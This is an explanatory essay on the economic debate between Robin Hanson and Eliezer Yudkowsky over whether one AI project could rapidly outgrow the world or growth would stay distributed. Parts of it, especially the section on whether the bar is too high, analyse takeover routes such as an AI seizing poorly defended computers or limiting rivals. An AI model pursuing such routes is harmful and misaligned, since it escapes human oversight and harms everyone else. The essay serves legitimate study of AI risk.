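# Lumpy or distributed innovation: the economic case against a local AI takeoff

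## What a local AI takeoff is, and who disputes it

A local AI takeoff is a hypothetical event in which one AI project, small at first, becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Its nickname, "foom", imitates the sound of an explosion. Among people who expect AI to transform the world, the main alternative is an economy-wide takeoff, in which AI greatly speeds up growth across many firms and countries and no single project gets far ahead.

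Whether a takeoff would be local matters a good deal for safety. If one project overtakes all the others, its AI's goals determine what happens to everyone else, so its builders have to get those goals right before the growth begins. Each project would still have to deal with rivals, customers and governments if many grew side by side, and those pressures could improve safety or worsen it.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against local takeoff since 2008, at first in a long exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects one. Hanson's objection comes from the study of economic growth. He says innovation arrives as many small improvements that spread widely, so a small project should not be able to out-innovate the rest of the world.

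### Four claims that travel together

People who worry about a takeoff tend to make four claims at once: machines will become very capable, this will happen soon, growth will then be fast, and one project will hold the gains. Readers who do not separate these claims can easily mistake Hanson for a general sceptic about AI.

Hanson accepts that machines could become very capable. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints his November 2008 list of points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly.

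The dispute was not mainly about when AI would arrive, either. Hanson's list included the remark that progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest it would come in the next few decades. Yudkowsky has been just as reluctant to name a date. In a comment under a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), he wrote that nobody has good knowledge of when human-level AI will come, and that his own actions seemed to imply a horizon of 8 to 40 years. He added that how long the takeoff lasts has little to do with how long people wait for it to start.

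Hanson looked at the rare occasions in the past when economic growth jumped to a faster rate, and he concluded that another jump might be due within a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double in a week to a month. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an essay on a later round of the same argument. An economy that doubled monthly would be about four thousand times larger after a year.

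Calling Hanson a gradualist is misleading unless one specifies what he expects to be gradual. Alexander retells the 2008 debate as a contest between a slow revolution, like those of farming and industry, and a very fast one, and he reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over as the leading gradualist. Christiano's best-known prediction is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This prediction is about how growth accelerates, and it could come true whether one company collected nearly all the new output or ten thousand companies shared it.

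Hanson denies the claim about who holds the gains. In the post that contained the 2008 list, he wrote that he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at less than 1 percent, and he read Yudkowsky as putting it at more than 10 percent. Yudkowsky saw the dispute the same way, writing two weeks later that most critics object to the "fast" part of his scenario, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part.

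### Lumpiness and spillover

Whether one project could hold the gains depends largely on two properties of innovation.

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. Opening a combination lock is about as lumpy as a problem can be, because a thief who knows five of the six digits still can't open it. Building a good city is near the other extreme, because cities work well mostly when people have got many details right. In 2010 Hanson used the example of cities to mock the idea that a brilliant theory of them could let its discoverers build one vastly better than all the rest. He thinks minds, too, work well mostly because of many details.

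Spillover is the benefit that others get from an innovation through copying, publication, staff moves, purchase or use. For example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart and his team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968, along with early versions of hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed, but others went on to use their inventions.

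The size of an advance and its secrecy each matter less without the other. A large advance that leaks at once moves everyone forward together. A project that keeps its small advances secret has them to itself, but everyone else can draw on one another's. A project gets far ahead of the world when it makes a large advance and keeps it secret, or when it accumulates small advances faster than everyone else combined.

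Hanson put this more generally in November 2008. He imagined firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked what determines how far the best product will outclass the second best. His list grew to fifteen factors. Some widen the gap, such as unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Others narrow it, such as information leaks and firms' need to buy inputs from one another. Yudkowsky said he agreed with every factor on the list as it then stood, and proposed several more. Much of his case rests on one of these, which he called recursivity, the speed at which what a competitor produces becomes a resource for producing more. He thought recursivity and the tendency of early wins to make later ones easier explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The two men therefore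 agreed on much of the framework but differed over what values to give the factors.

### The two positions

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but on this subject he relies most on concepts from the study of economic growth, because many researchers have tested them on many cases. In 2008 he guessed that the first human-level machines would be emulations, or detailed computer copies of particular human brains, and that they were two to six decades away. Alexander points out that machine learning has since moved much faster than brain copying, and thinks this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant. It certainly counts against Hanson's guess about which technology would come first, but his argument about who gains from innovation does not depend on that guess, and he applied it to ordinary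 software from the start. He also gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that his historical series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, when it published the debate as a book. He credits the idea of runaway self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good. By his own definition of the event, from December 2008, a "fast" takeoff is over within hours or weeks, and the AI that comes out of it is "way the hell smarter" than everything else. It can soon deliver technology that humans would need decades to develop, probably including machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He expects this because an AI that can improve its own thinking can use each gain to find the next. He also holds that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, the general design of a thinking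 system, rather than content, the particular knowledge and skills it holds. He thinks architecture consists mostly of deep insights, which a small team could have.

The definition leaves some room for a slower takeoff. Ten days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. One objection in the comments was that an AI visible after the first year would give the world a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is hard but hardly unheard of. Allowing two years is a real concession to the economist's way of thinking, because nobody can copy anything over a weekend, but over two years staff change jobs and rivals run their own experiments. The longer the takeoff lasts, the more the case for it depends on secrecy or on a lead that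 keeps widening by itself.

They also disagreed about how much growth the scenario involves. Hanson measured capability by something like economic product. There are nearly ten billion people, so an AI able to take over the world must be roughly ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) bigger than one person, and it presumably starts out far smaller than one person. He therefore put the growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, within about a week. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong. He pictured some years of work to get an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it had molecular technology, then further growth with that technology's help. On his account, much of the growth happens before anything dramatic begins, which makes the scenario less extravagant but also leaves years in which other projects may be advancing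 too.

### From the blog posts to the present

The two men were then co-authors of the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and they argued there from June to December 2008, most intensively in the last two months. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts.

In June 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person at a private event of Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson 2011), the motion began with the claim that whoever starts an intelligence explosion will soon control a far bigger share of the world that follows than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The motion is milder than foom, since a person could vote for it and still think that no single project would outgrow everyone else put together. But it isolates the point in dispute, because it concerns the first-movers' share of the world and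 not the overall growth rate.

The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. The change is very weak evidence for either side, because 20 fewer people voted the second time and both men's totals fell. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

MIRI published the book in 2013, with the blog posts, a transcript of the Jane Street debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. That September Bryan Caplan responded on the economics site Econlib (2013). He agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in a decentralised way, without a sudden foom or a dramatic first-mover advantage. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. Caplan observed that clever people who devote their lives to studying intelligence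 do not seem to get any cleverer, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. In 2016 he still thought Hanson had won the foom debate.

Caplan's comment is weak evidence that the view appealed to economists other than Hanson, since Caplan is Hanson's colleague at George Mason and gave no separate reason for expecting decentralisation. The comment is more useful for showing that people can agree on one of the four claims and disagree on another. Caplan doubted the claim about capable machines, which Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted, but he sided with Hanson on who would gain.

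Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which takes seriously the possibility of a single dominant project. Hanson complained that Bostrom had assumed a local explosion without arguing for it. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

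### The premises

Hanson's case against a local takeoff rests on about six premises, some of which matter more than others. For instance, even if AI progress turned out to be lumpy, his conclusion could still hold if spillover were strong.

1. The earlier jumps in growth, above all farming and industry, are fair precedents for AI, and in those jumps the first movers did not end up with nearly everything.
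2. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and technologies seldom leap far ahead of their trend.
3. Intelligence is no exception. A capable mind consists mostly of content, and no undiscovered insight into architecture is powerful enough to make up for the lack of it.
4. Rivals can copy, buy or build on an advance before its owner turns it into a decisive lead.
5. The project starts with a small share of the world's resources, including compute (the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models), so it cannot win by size alone.
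6. When AI systems take over the work of improving AI systems, they speed up the leader and its rivals to a similar degree.

The case against a local AI takeoff is reassuring only if a takeoff across the whole economy would be reasonably safe. The case itself doesn't depend on that assumption.

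## Why one project would have to out-innovate the world

Hanson's argument starts from the fact that a small project can end up bigger than everyone else combined only if it grows faster than everyone else combined. A project can grow by making things or by taking them, so it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world put together or seize resources faster than their owners can protect them. Since the rest of the world is already trying hard to innovate, Hanson asks what would let one small project do it so much better.

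### The growth condition

Let s be the project's size divided by the size of the rest of the world, so that the two are level when s = 1. "Size" here is capability in Hanson's sense, something like economic product. If the project grows at a steady rate gp and the rest of the world at a steady rate gw, then after a time t

s(t) = s0 · exp((gp − gw)t)

where s0 is the starting ratio and exp is the exponential function. The project catches up only if gp exceeds gw, and how soon it does so depends on the difference between the two.

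Suppose the project starts at one-millionth the size of the rest of the world. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by slightly more than a million, so the project needs about 20 doublings relative to everyone else to catch up. If it has four weeks, it must double every 1.4 days. The rest of the world's growth barely matters over so short a time. Even if everyone else doubled once in that time, the project would need only one more doubling.

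The time allowed matters much more than the starting size. A project that began a thousand times larger, at one-thousandth the size of the rest of the world, would still need ten doublings. Over the two years Yudkowsky was willing to grant, 20 doublings would mean one about every five weeks. If the rest of the world were doubling monthly, as Hanson expects after the transition, the project would need 44 doublings while the rest of the world made 24. It would have to grow about 1.8 times as fast as everyone else for two years, which would be difficult but far less outlandish than doubling every day and a half.

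### Feedback that works for everyone

Both sides of this dispute expect growth rates to rise. People who expect a local takeoff think gp would climb, because better software helps its makers write still better software. Hanson accepts that such loops exist but argues that they also operate outside the project, so gw climbs too. If they work nearly as well for everyone else, the difference between the two rates stays small however high they go. He can therefore predict an economy that doubles every month and still deny that one project would end up with most of it.

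A loop open to everyone can still favour whoever is already largest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate through growth alone, without attacking anyone. If economies grow faster as they get larger, an initial lead widens by itself. Take two economies of sizes 2 and 1, each growing at a rate proportional to its own size. By the time the larger has grown fivefold, the smaller has grown by only two-thirds, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6, although both have the same loop. This is a serious consideration for big countries and alliances (Forethought puts the United States and its allies at more than half of world output already), but a project a millionth the size of the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would benefit only if the rest of the world consisted of still smaller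 parts that shared nothing with one another.

How far a small project would have to outperform its rivals depends on how research output grows with effort. If output is proportional to effort, a project with a millionth of the world's resources must get a million times as much from each unit of resources just to match the world's output of improvements. The real factor is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If output grows only with the square root of effort, for example, the project would have to produce a thousand times as much as an ordinary project of its size.

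Yudkowsky thinks gains that large are possible. In one of the last exchanges reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he guessed that the thinking part of science could go at least a thousand times faster if scientists stopped chasing red herrings, clinging to silly ideas and going to the bathroom. He also denied that the world is trying as hard as Hanson supposes, since companies and universities routinely hinder their own scientists, wasting more than a tenth of their potential. Hanson answered that seeing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell you how to build a car. Some of the gains Yudkowsky listed, such as never needing the bathroom, come simply from running on a computer, so every AI team would get them.

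### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

In November 2008 Hanson put the problem as a pitch to an investor. Companies use tools to make tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves together unusually fast because each one helps improve the next. He thought at most three such bursts in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. In the pitch, a company called UberTool Corp says it has found a set of tools with this property. It plans to spend millions improving them, selling a few minor patents along the way but keeping the main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

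Yudkowsky replied that the company would have to do something on the scale of the invention of human brains, and that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows.

Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to the plan. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he then ran a skilled team along these lines for years. He had a long head start in what Hanson calls the most powerful invention of the century. Yet his tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come gradually from a large community of builders and users.

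Yudkowsky attributed the failure to the weakness of the loop. He borrowed the number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. When k is below one, the reaction dies out, and improvements can die out in the same way. If every gain in speed leads to another gain one-fifth as large, an initial improvement of 20 percent grows to 24 percent, then to 24.8, and never passes 25. Engelbart could help people cut and paste, but the hard part of writing or inventing takes place in the brain. If typing and retyping made up only a tenth as much of the work as Engelbart supposed, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent. Hanson found such low figures hard to believe, and asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 percent more productive than one without. Yudkowsky said that office productivity was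 irrelevant, because only gains that go into making better tools can compound.

His other explanation is very close to Hanson's. A company that produces 1 percent of the progress it uses can apply its private improvements only to that 1 percent, so a 50 percent gain in its productivity speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. When there are a thousand times as many brains outside the company as inside it, the company won't get far ahead by either keeping its small advantage or selling it.

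So the two men largely agreed about why Engelbart's team didn't take off. The case is also a weak test of the whole UberTool plan, because Engelbart never tried to keep his inventions for himself. It tests only whether a small team with a good loop races ahead, and one example can't show that this never happens. Yudkowsky disputed whether the case carries over to AI, because an AI does the thinking itself. If it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world now does, the 1 percent would rise towards 100, and the loop would include nearly everything that drives its progress.

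### What secrecy costs

Hanson had been arguing against that hope since 1999, when he wrote an essay about what he called dreams of autarky. He thought futurists habitually imagine space colonies, factories and software that need far less from the rest of the economy than real ones do. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead.

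A software team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, and the revenue pays for its next project. A team that keeps the improvement secret stops others from building on it, but gives up that revenue and the chance for customers to find faults and suggest features.

A secretive project gives up less than a completely isolated one, because it can still buy other people's products and read their papers. It therefore doesn't have to match the world's output of innovation to grow faster than the world. It could use everything others release, add a little of its own, and share none of that addition. But whatever others release raises both growth rates, gp and gw, equally, so only the private addition closes the gap, and a small addition closes it very slowly. A project that started at one-millionth of the world's size and grew half a percentage point a year faster would need about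 2,800 years to catch up. Yudkowsky offered the investor Warren Buffett as a real example of someone whose money has long grown faster than the economy. Buffett became very rich, but his fortune is still much smaller than the economy.

AI might also make secrecy easier. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that once AI systems do all the research, no human employees will be left to leak it. He thought even a small nation with a large head start could then outgrow everyone else, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. The outcome depends heavily on how fast advances leak from AI developers.

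### The blacksmith and Bostrom's graph

Hanson combined these points in his 2014 response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a system that rises past the level of one adult with ordinary tools, then reaches a "crossover" after which its own work drives most of its further improvement, and finally matches the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom thinks this is more likely to take minutes to years than decades. In his graph, the system's line climbs steeply while the lines for one human and for all humanity stay flat.

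Hanson read the flat lines as an assumption that the project shares nothing and that everybody else's tools hardly improve in the meantime, which would make gw in the formula about zero. This reading may be a little unfair to Bostrom, who defined both levels by present-day humanity and so may have meant the lines only as a yardstick. The assumption is harmless over a few days but not over several years. Hanson makes a stronger complaint about the steep line, which is that Bostrom never argued for a local explosion.

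Hanson thought the steep climb implausible because he saw "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes many good modules, or specialised parts. A system that innovates much better than the world across a wide range of subjects would need much better versions of thousands of these modules. He did not think a project on the scale of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce that many.

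He compared the idea to how someone in the year 1000 might imagine industry, knowing only that it was coming, would be powerful, and involved iron and coal. They might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square while everyone bows. Real industry is spread across thousands of places, took thousands of inventions to develop, and needs thousands of people to run it.

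The comparison illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it. It fits AI only if intelligence is also made up of thousands of separately invented parts, which Yudkowsky denies. The owner of a good program can also run it on every machine he can get, whereas a blacksmith who builds one good furnace has only that furnace, and this difference favours Yudkowsky.

### What puts the best far ahead of the second best

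Hanson's 2008 post "Friendliness Factors" gave a more general list of fifteen factors. The list is a useful inventory of what could change the terms in the formula. The title annoyed Yudkowsky, who uses "friendly" to describe an AI's goals and pointed out that a mind more powerful than everyone else could still be friendly. He thought the post was really about local versus global takeoff.

Differences in resources set the starting ratio between competitors. Cumulative advantage, in which one win makes the next easier, lets the leader's growth rate rise as it grows. So does the chance to be first to seize something worth far more than the resources needed to take and defend it. Lumpy design allows a project to jump ahead in one step, which a formula for smooth growth doesn't capture. Competitors also end up further apart when they work longer or spend more before anyone compares results.

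Leaks, shared standards and interdependence all raise gw whenever gp rises. Shared standards make leaks more useful, since a stolen part is worth much more to someone whose machine it fits. Interdependence means that a winner's suppliers gain too. Antitrust law can stop one firm from winning too much, but other laws can widen the gap by preventing competitors from sharing.

Some factors have mixed effects on how far one project gets ahead. With more competitors, the best exceeds the second best by less but exceeds the average by more. A crowded race among AI developers could therefore keep the leader close to its nearest rival while leaving most of the world far behind. Firms that own stakes in each other will share more information, but they will also mind less if one of them wins by a wide margin.

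Another factor is how sensitive customers are to quality. At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky cited Carl Shulman's analysis, in which a company whose brain emulations run 10 percent faster soon controls the whole market. Hanson said that being 10 percent better at one thing, or even twice as good, is seldom a huge advantage, because products compete on many dimensions. Yudkowsky had himself just cited a study of factories in which productivity varied fivefold, yet the worst took ten years to close. He conceded the point "in real life", though "only because the market is inefficient".

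Most of the factors Yudkowsky added to the list are ways AI projects might differ from lawnmower companies. Projects built on very different designs will vary more in performance and have less use for each other's parts. Competitors who think they are racing for a single enormous prize, or who want different things from the future, will share less than fellow scientists do. Many people can use the same design, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can shut other AIs out of them. He also mentioned factors that other people stress, such as binding agreements to divide the proceeds and the possibility that a winner splits into many separate parties.

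Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, the addition Yudkowsky cared about most, and he saw no reason for AIs to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He had said which way most of the factors push, but not how strongly, so two people could accept the whole list and still differ more than tenfold over the odds of a local takeoff.

### Two exceptions

Hanson allows that one project could beat the world if it made a large enough discovery about the architecture of thinking systems. In 2011 he described an insight that lets one team's AI search for more insights better than all the other teams together, even though the others share their results. The AI finds another insight, rebuilds itself, and repeats the process until it can learn the world's specialised knowledge faster than the world can. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016)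 reprints a passage from Hanson's book on an economy of brain emulations. In it, Hanson writes that a believer in this scenario has to assume that such a powerful set of innovations exists, that nobody has found it yet, and that one team will find it first and keep it secret for long enough. Hanson wrote that this looked to him suspiciously like "a super-villain comic book plot".

In December 2008, Hanson supposed a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness. Together they multiply it by a million, which he said would be nowhere near enough. He concluded this because he was starting from an AI much weaker than a single person. A real project has staff, money and computers from the beginning, so its fair starting point is well above that. If effectiveness translates directly into size, a millionfold gain is just enough for a project that starts at one-millionth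 the size of the rest of the world to match it, and each tenfold increase in starting size removes about three of the insights the project would need.

His other exception, which he spelled out in 2017, is a threshold or an economy of scale that makes a system somewhat larger than its rivals disproportionately more capable. He finds brain emulation the most plausible case. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the team that fixes the last fault could gain a great deal at once. In 2008 Yudkowsky had described such a race, in which the first working emulations run ten thousand times faster than a human brain and a one-day lead amounts to about 27 years of research. He didn't expect this to happen, and he pointed out that the advantage disappears if computers are still too slow to run the emulations quickly. Whether today's AI has comparable economies of scale depends largely on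 who controls the computers.

### Whether the bar is too high

A project must meet Hanson's condition to outgrow the world by honest trade, but it might need much less to take control. Hanson partly grants this. In the passage that Muehlhauser reprints, the AI becomes better than everyone else at "key tasks of theft or innovation", so it could win by theft alone. But Hanson still describes its opponent as an entire world economy working to protect itself.

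That probably overstates how hard theft is. Property owners mostly guard their own property, so a thief can choose the worst-defended targets and never has to overcome the world's combined security. Theft also changes both sides of the ratio, because whatever the project gains, the rest of the world loses. Suppose a thousandth of the world's computing power is badly defended, and a project that starts with a millionth takes all of it. The project has then grown a thousandfold, which is ten of its twenty doublings, without improving its own intelligence. Hanson's argument about thousands of modules is also weaker here, because an AI needs to be good at only one trade to break into computers, rather than at almost everything, as it would to out-innovate the world.

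But theft is a limited way to keep growing. Owners notice and fix the weakness or switch off the machines. Much of what makes an economy productive, such as skilled staff and customers' trust, is hard to steal in a usable form. A conspicuous thief also faces police and armies. Theft seems more likely to let a project skip some of the early doublings than to achieve all twenty, unless the project steals something that lets it resist these responses.

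The condition also depends on the difference between two growth rates, which a project can widen by slowing its rivals. RAND, the American policy research organisation, sets out two views of an early lead in human-level AI. In the view more familiar to economists, rivals invest and imitate, so the lead erodes, and the main uncertainty is how fast. In the other, the leader uses its early advantage to put a lasting limit on its rivals' ability to compete. A project that could do this while still much smaller than the rest of the world would no longer have to double every day and a half, because its rivals would not be catching up.

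## What past changes in the rate of growth show about first movers

Hanson treats farming and industry as precedents for AI. He uses them to forecast how fast the next economy will grow and to identify a trend in the share of the gains that goes to whoever starts each new economy. Only the trend is evidence against a local takeoff, though the forecast attracts more attention.

### Three periods of steady growth

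Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. For nearly all of that time nobody recorded output. The economic historian Brad DeLong had inferred it from population, since consumption per person long stayed roughly constant, and Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer ones. He found that three periods of exponential growth fit the series well. These are the figures from the fit he prefers:

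| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the period before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The speed-up for foraging is relative to the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson treats brain growth as a possible earlier growth period, though brain size isn't a kind of output.

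To join one period to the next, he used a formula that lets a transition be sharp or gradual:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy and y is the new one, each growing at its own steady rate. Output switches abruptly to whichever economy is bigger when a is large, and the two blend over a long time when a is close to zero. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. He thinks farming arrived sharply because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, while industry arrived slowly because it worked alongside farming. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories improved farming.

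The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's fit, the industrial part of the economy overtakes the older part only in 2020, and the growth of the late twentieth century, when output doubled about every 15 years, is a blend of the two. Later data don't match the fit. With his parameters, output should have been doubling about every 13 years by 2010, and growth should have been speeding up. But the grant-maker Open Philanthropy puts world output in 2019 at twice its level in 2000, a doubling in 19 years, which is slower than in the late twentieth century.

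Open Philanthropy also reads the long record differently, arguing that the world economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown, so growth has been faster than exponential all along. Hanson had tested a simple curve of this kind, a hyperbola. It missed the data by an average of 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for his own fits, and it reached infinity in 2004. More flexible versions do not reach infinity in 2004. If one of them is right, there were no clean breaks between periods, which makes it harder to say who moved first.

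### From three periods to a fourth

To forecast the next period, Hanson assumes its speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2004), he predicts a doubling time of 7 to 16 days, starting within about 70 years, and calls the prediction remarkably precise.

The precision depends on the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which has the same number of free parameters as his preferred model and fits almost as well. It needs an extra period between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he finds hard to interpret. From that fit, the next doubling time could be about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years. When he fitted both models only to data up to 1900 and projected the next century, the sum of exponentials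 did better. It projected 35-fold growth in output and his preferred model projected 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

In 2008 Hanson set out the forecast for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that the economy doubles every 15 years and that past transitions sped growth up by 60 to 250 times, so it would soon double in a week to a month. But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months, so his range doesn't follow from his figures. The 6.3-year doubling time would give roughly a week to a month, but the world economy has yet to double that fast.

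The series has 54 data points, but it is much less informative than that number suggests. Only two points are earlier than 10,000 BC, so nearly the whole foraging period rests on guesses of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million some time later. More importantly, the forecast treats each transition as one draw from a distribution, and the output series contains only two transitions. Brain growth adds a third if one accepts it. Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" in the May 2000 draft that a very dramatic change was likely within a century, but wrote in the final version's abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" one, which is about as much as two or three cases can support. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise leaves it unclear how much weight these trends deserve.

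### Who gained

A fast new economy could belong to one project or to everybody. Hanson addressed this question with a different comparison in *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008). He wrote that early adopters gained from every past transition to faster growth, but seem to have gained less each time.

The ancestors of modern humans took over the niche of their nearest relatives and shared nothing with them. The first farmers soon outnumbered foragers, but foragers could learn to farm. Latecomers gained a great deal from the industrial revolution. Britain, which started it, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe as a whole pulled further ahead of everyone else.

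Hanson's main explanation is that information leaked more each time. If an innovation can't pass between lineages, it spreads only when those who have it displace those who don't. Once people can imitate, talk and trade, it spreads without displacement. He also thinks that people who depend on each other find it harder to displace each other, and that the world has become interdependent on ever larger scales.

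Hanson adds a third explanation, based on the number of generations in a doubling time. A foraging economy took some 9,000 human generations to double, a farming economy about 36, and an industrial economy less than one. If a pioneer's lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, the pioneer's descendants now have fewer generations in which to multiply. Hanson warned that this explanation is sensitive to changes in the length of a generation. People can copy an AI program in minutes, so the explanation gives little reason to expect that the first mover in AI would gain only a small advantage.

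Hanson's trend carries over to AI only if copying speeds up about as much as growth does, an assumption that deserves more scrutiny than it got. Industrial latecomers could start decades behind and still catch up because economies doubled only a few times in those decades. If the new economy doubles every two weeks and rivals need six months to copy it, the pioneers will have doubled 13 times and grown about eight-thousandfold. Copying might speed up enough, since the copiers would have fast machines too. But a commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that factories and farms are easy to study from outside, while a developer can keep an AI's code on its own servers.

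The trend is a ranking of three events, and even if it continues, there could still be large inequalities between groups. In November 2008 Hanson granted that a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did. He was ruling out a far more extreme outcome, in which an AI in a basement takes over the world within weeks.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky thinks the most telling precedent is the oldest one, the split between humans and chimpanzees. They separated only a few million years ago and still share most of their genes, yet humans took over the planet and chimpanzees shared none of the gains. He concludes that a small change in brain design can have an enormous effect.

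In one of the posts that he and Hanson reprint, Yudkowsky imagines two observers in the time of early humans arguing about the species' prospects. The sceptic argues from economics that chimpanzees, which have 95 percent of the same genes, should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas, and that even a species that is worse at everything can gain from trade. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee contributes could be worth. Asked why such a small difference should matter so much, the believer can only guess at reasons, such as a critical threshold in cognition, or learning that compounds during childhood.

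Hanson accepts that humans won completely, but he attributes this to culture. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he argues that culture gives only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, and then the benefits grow quickly. Language made human culture more precise and portable, and free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it. Chimpanzees were below the threshold and could neither copy humans nor usefully work with them. This explanation does not require a great advance in brain architecture.

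The population record gives Hanson some support. By his figures, the early human population grew from about ten thousand to about four million over two million years. Whatever first set humans apart raised the rate at which they accumulated abilities, but that rate was still very low, and their numbers did not suddenly jump. Yudkowsky would call two million years quick, because evolution usually needs much longer to build anything complicated.

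Paul Christiano has a different answer, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unmade for a long time. Alexander's essay compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sells millions of units as soon as it does. AI companies want useful systems and will make easy improvements as they find them, so they should leave fewer for later. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people are aiming for generality, but he denied that this makes a smooth path likely. Alexander came away thinking the chimpanzee case deserves little weight, and that seems right, since both men can explain it.

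The disagreement matters because each explanation implies a different dangerous gap. If brain design was decisive, one AI project could find a better design and leave the others behind. If the barrier to sharing was decisive, AI projects that can read one another's papers and hire one another's staff should stay close together, but humans might still be left behind as chimpanzees were. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person can't install an improved cortical algorithm, even if AIs trade such algorithms freely among themselves. Hanson replied by asking why an AI with better methods would choose war over trade.

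### The unchanging brain

Yudkowsky's other objection is that all of Hanson's growth curves come from a world in which human brains did the inventing. People acquired writing, cities and science, but their brains stayed much the same. He compares this to a jumper who keeps leaping to better islands but never gets new legs. An AI that redesigns itself would have new legs after every jump, so he sees no reason for its growth to be limited to a doubling time extrapolated from the farming and industrial eras.

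Yudkowsky complained in June 2008 that Hanson would apparently forecast the same one-month doubling time whether the next great innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years for the drugs. Hanson answered that his forecast was unconditional, meaning that it was made without knowing which innovation comes next. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also gives anyone who knows, or thinks they know, what comes next good reason to depart from the forecast.

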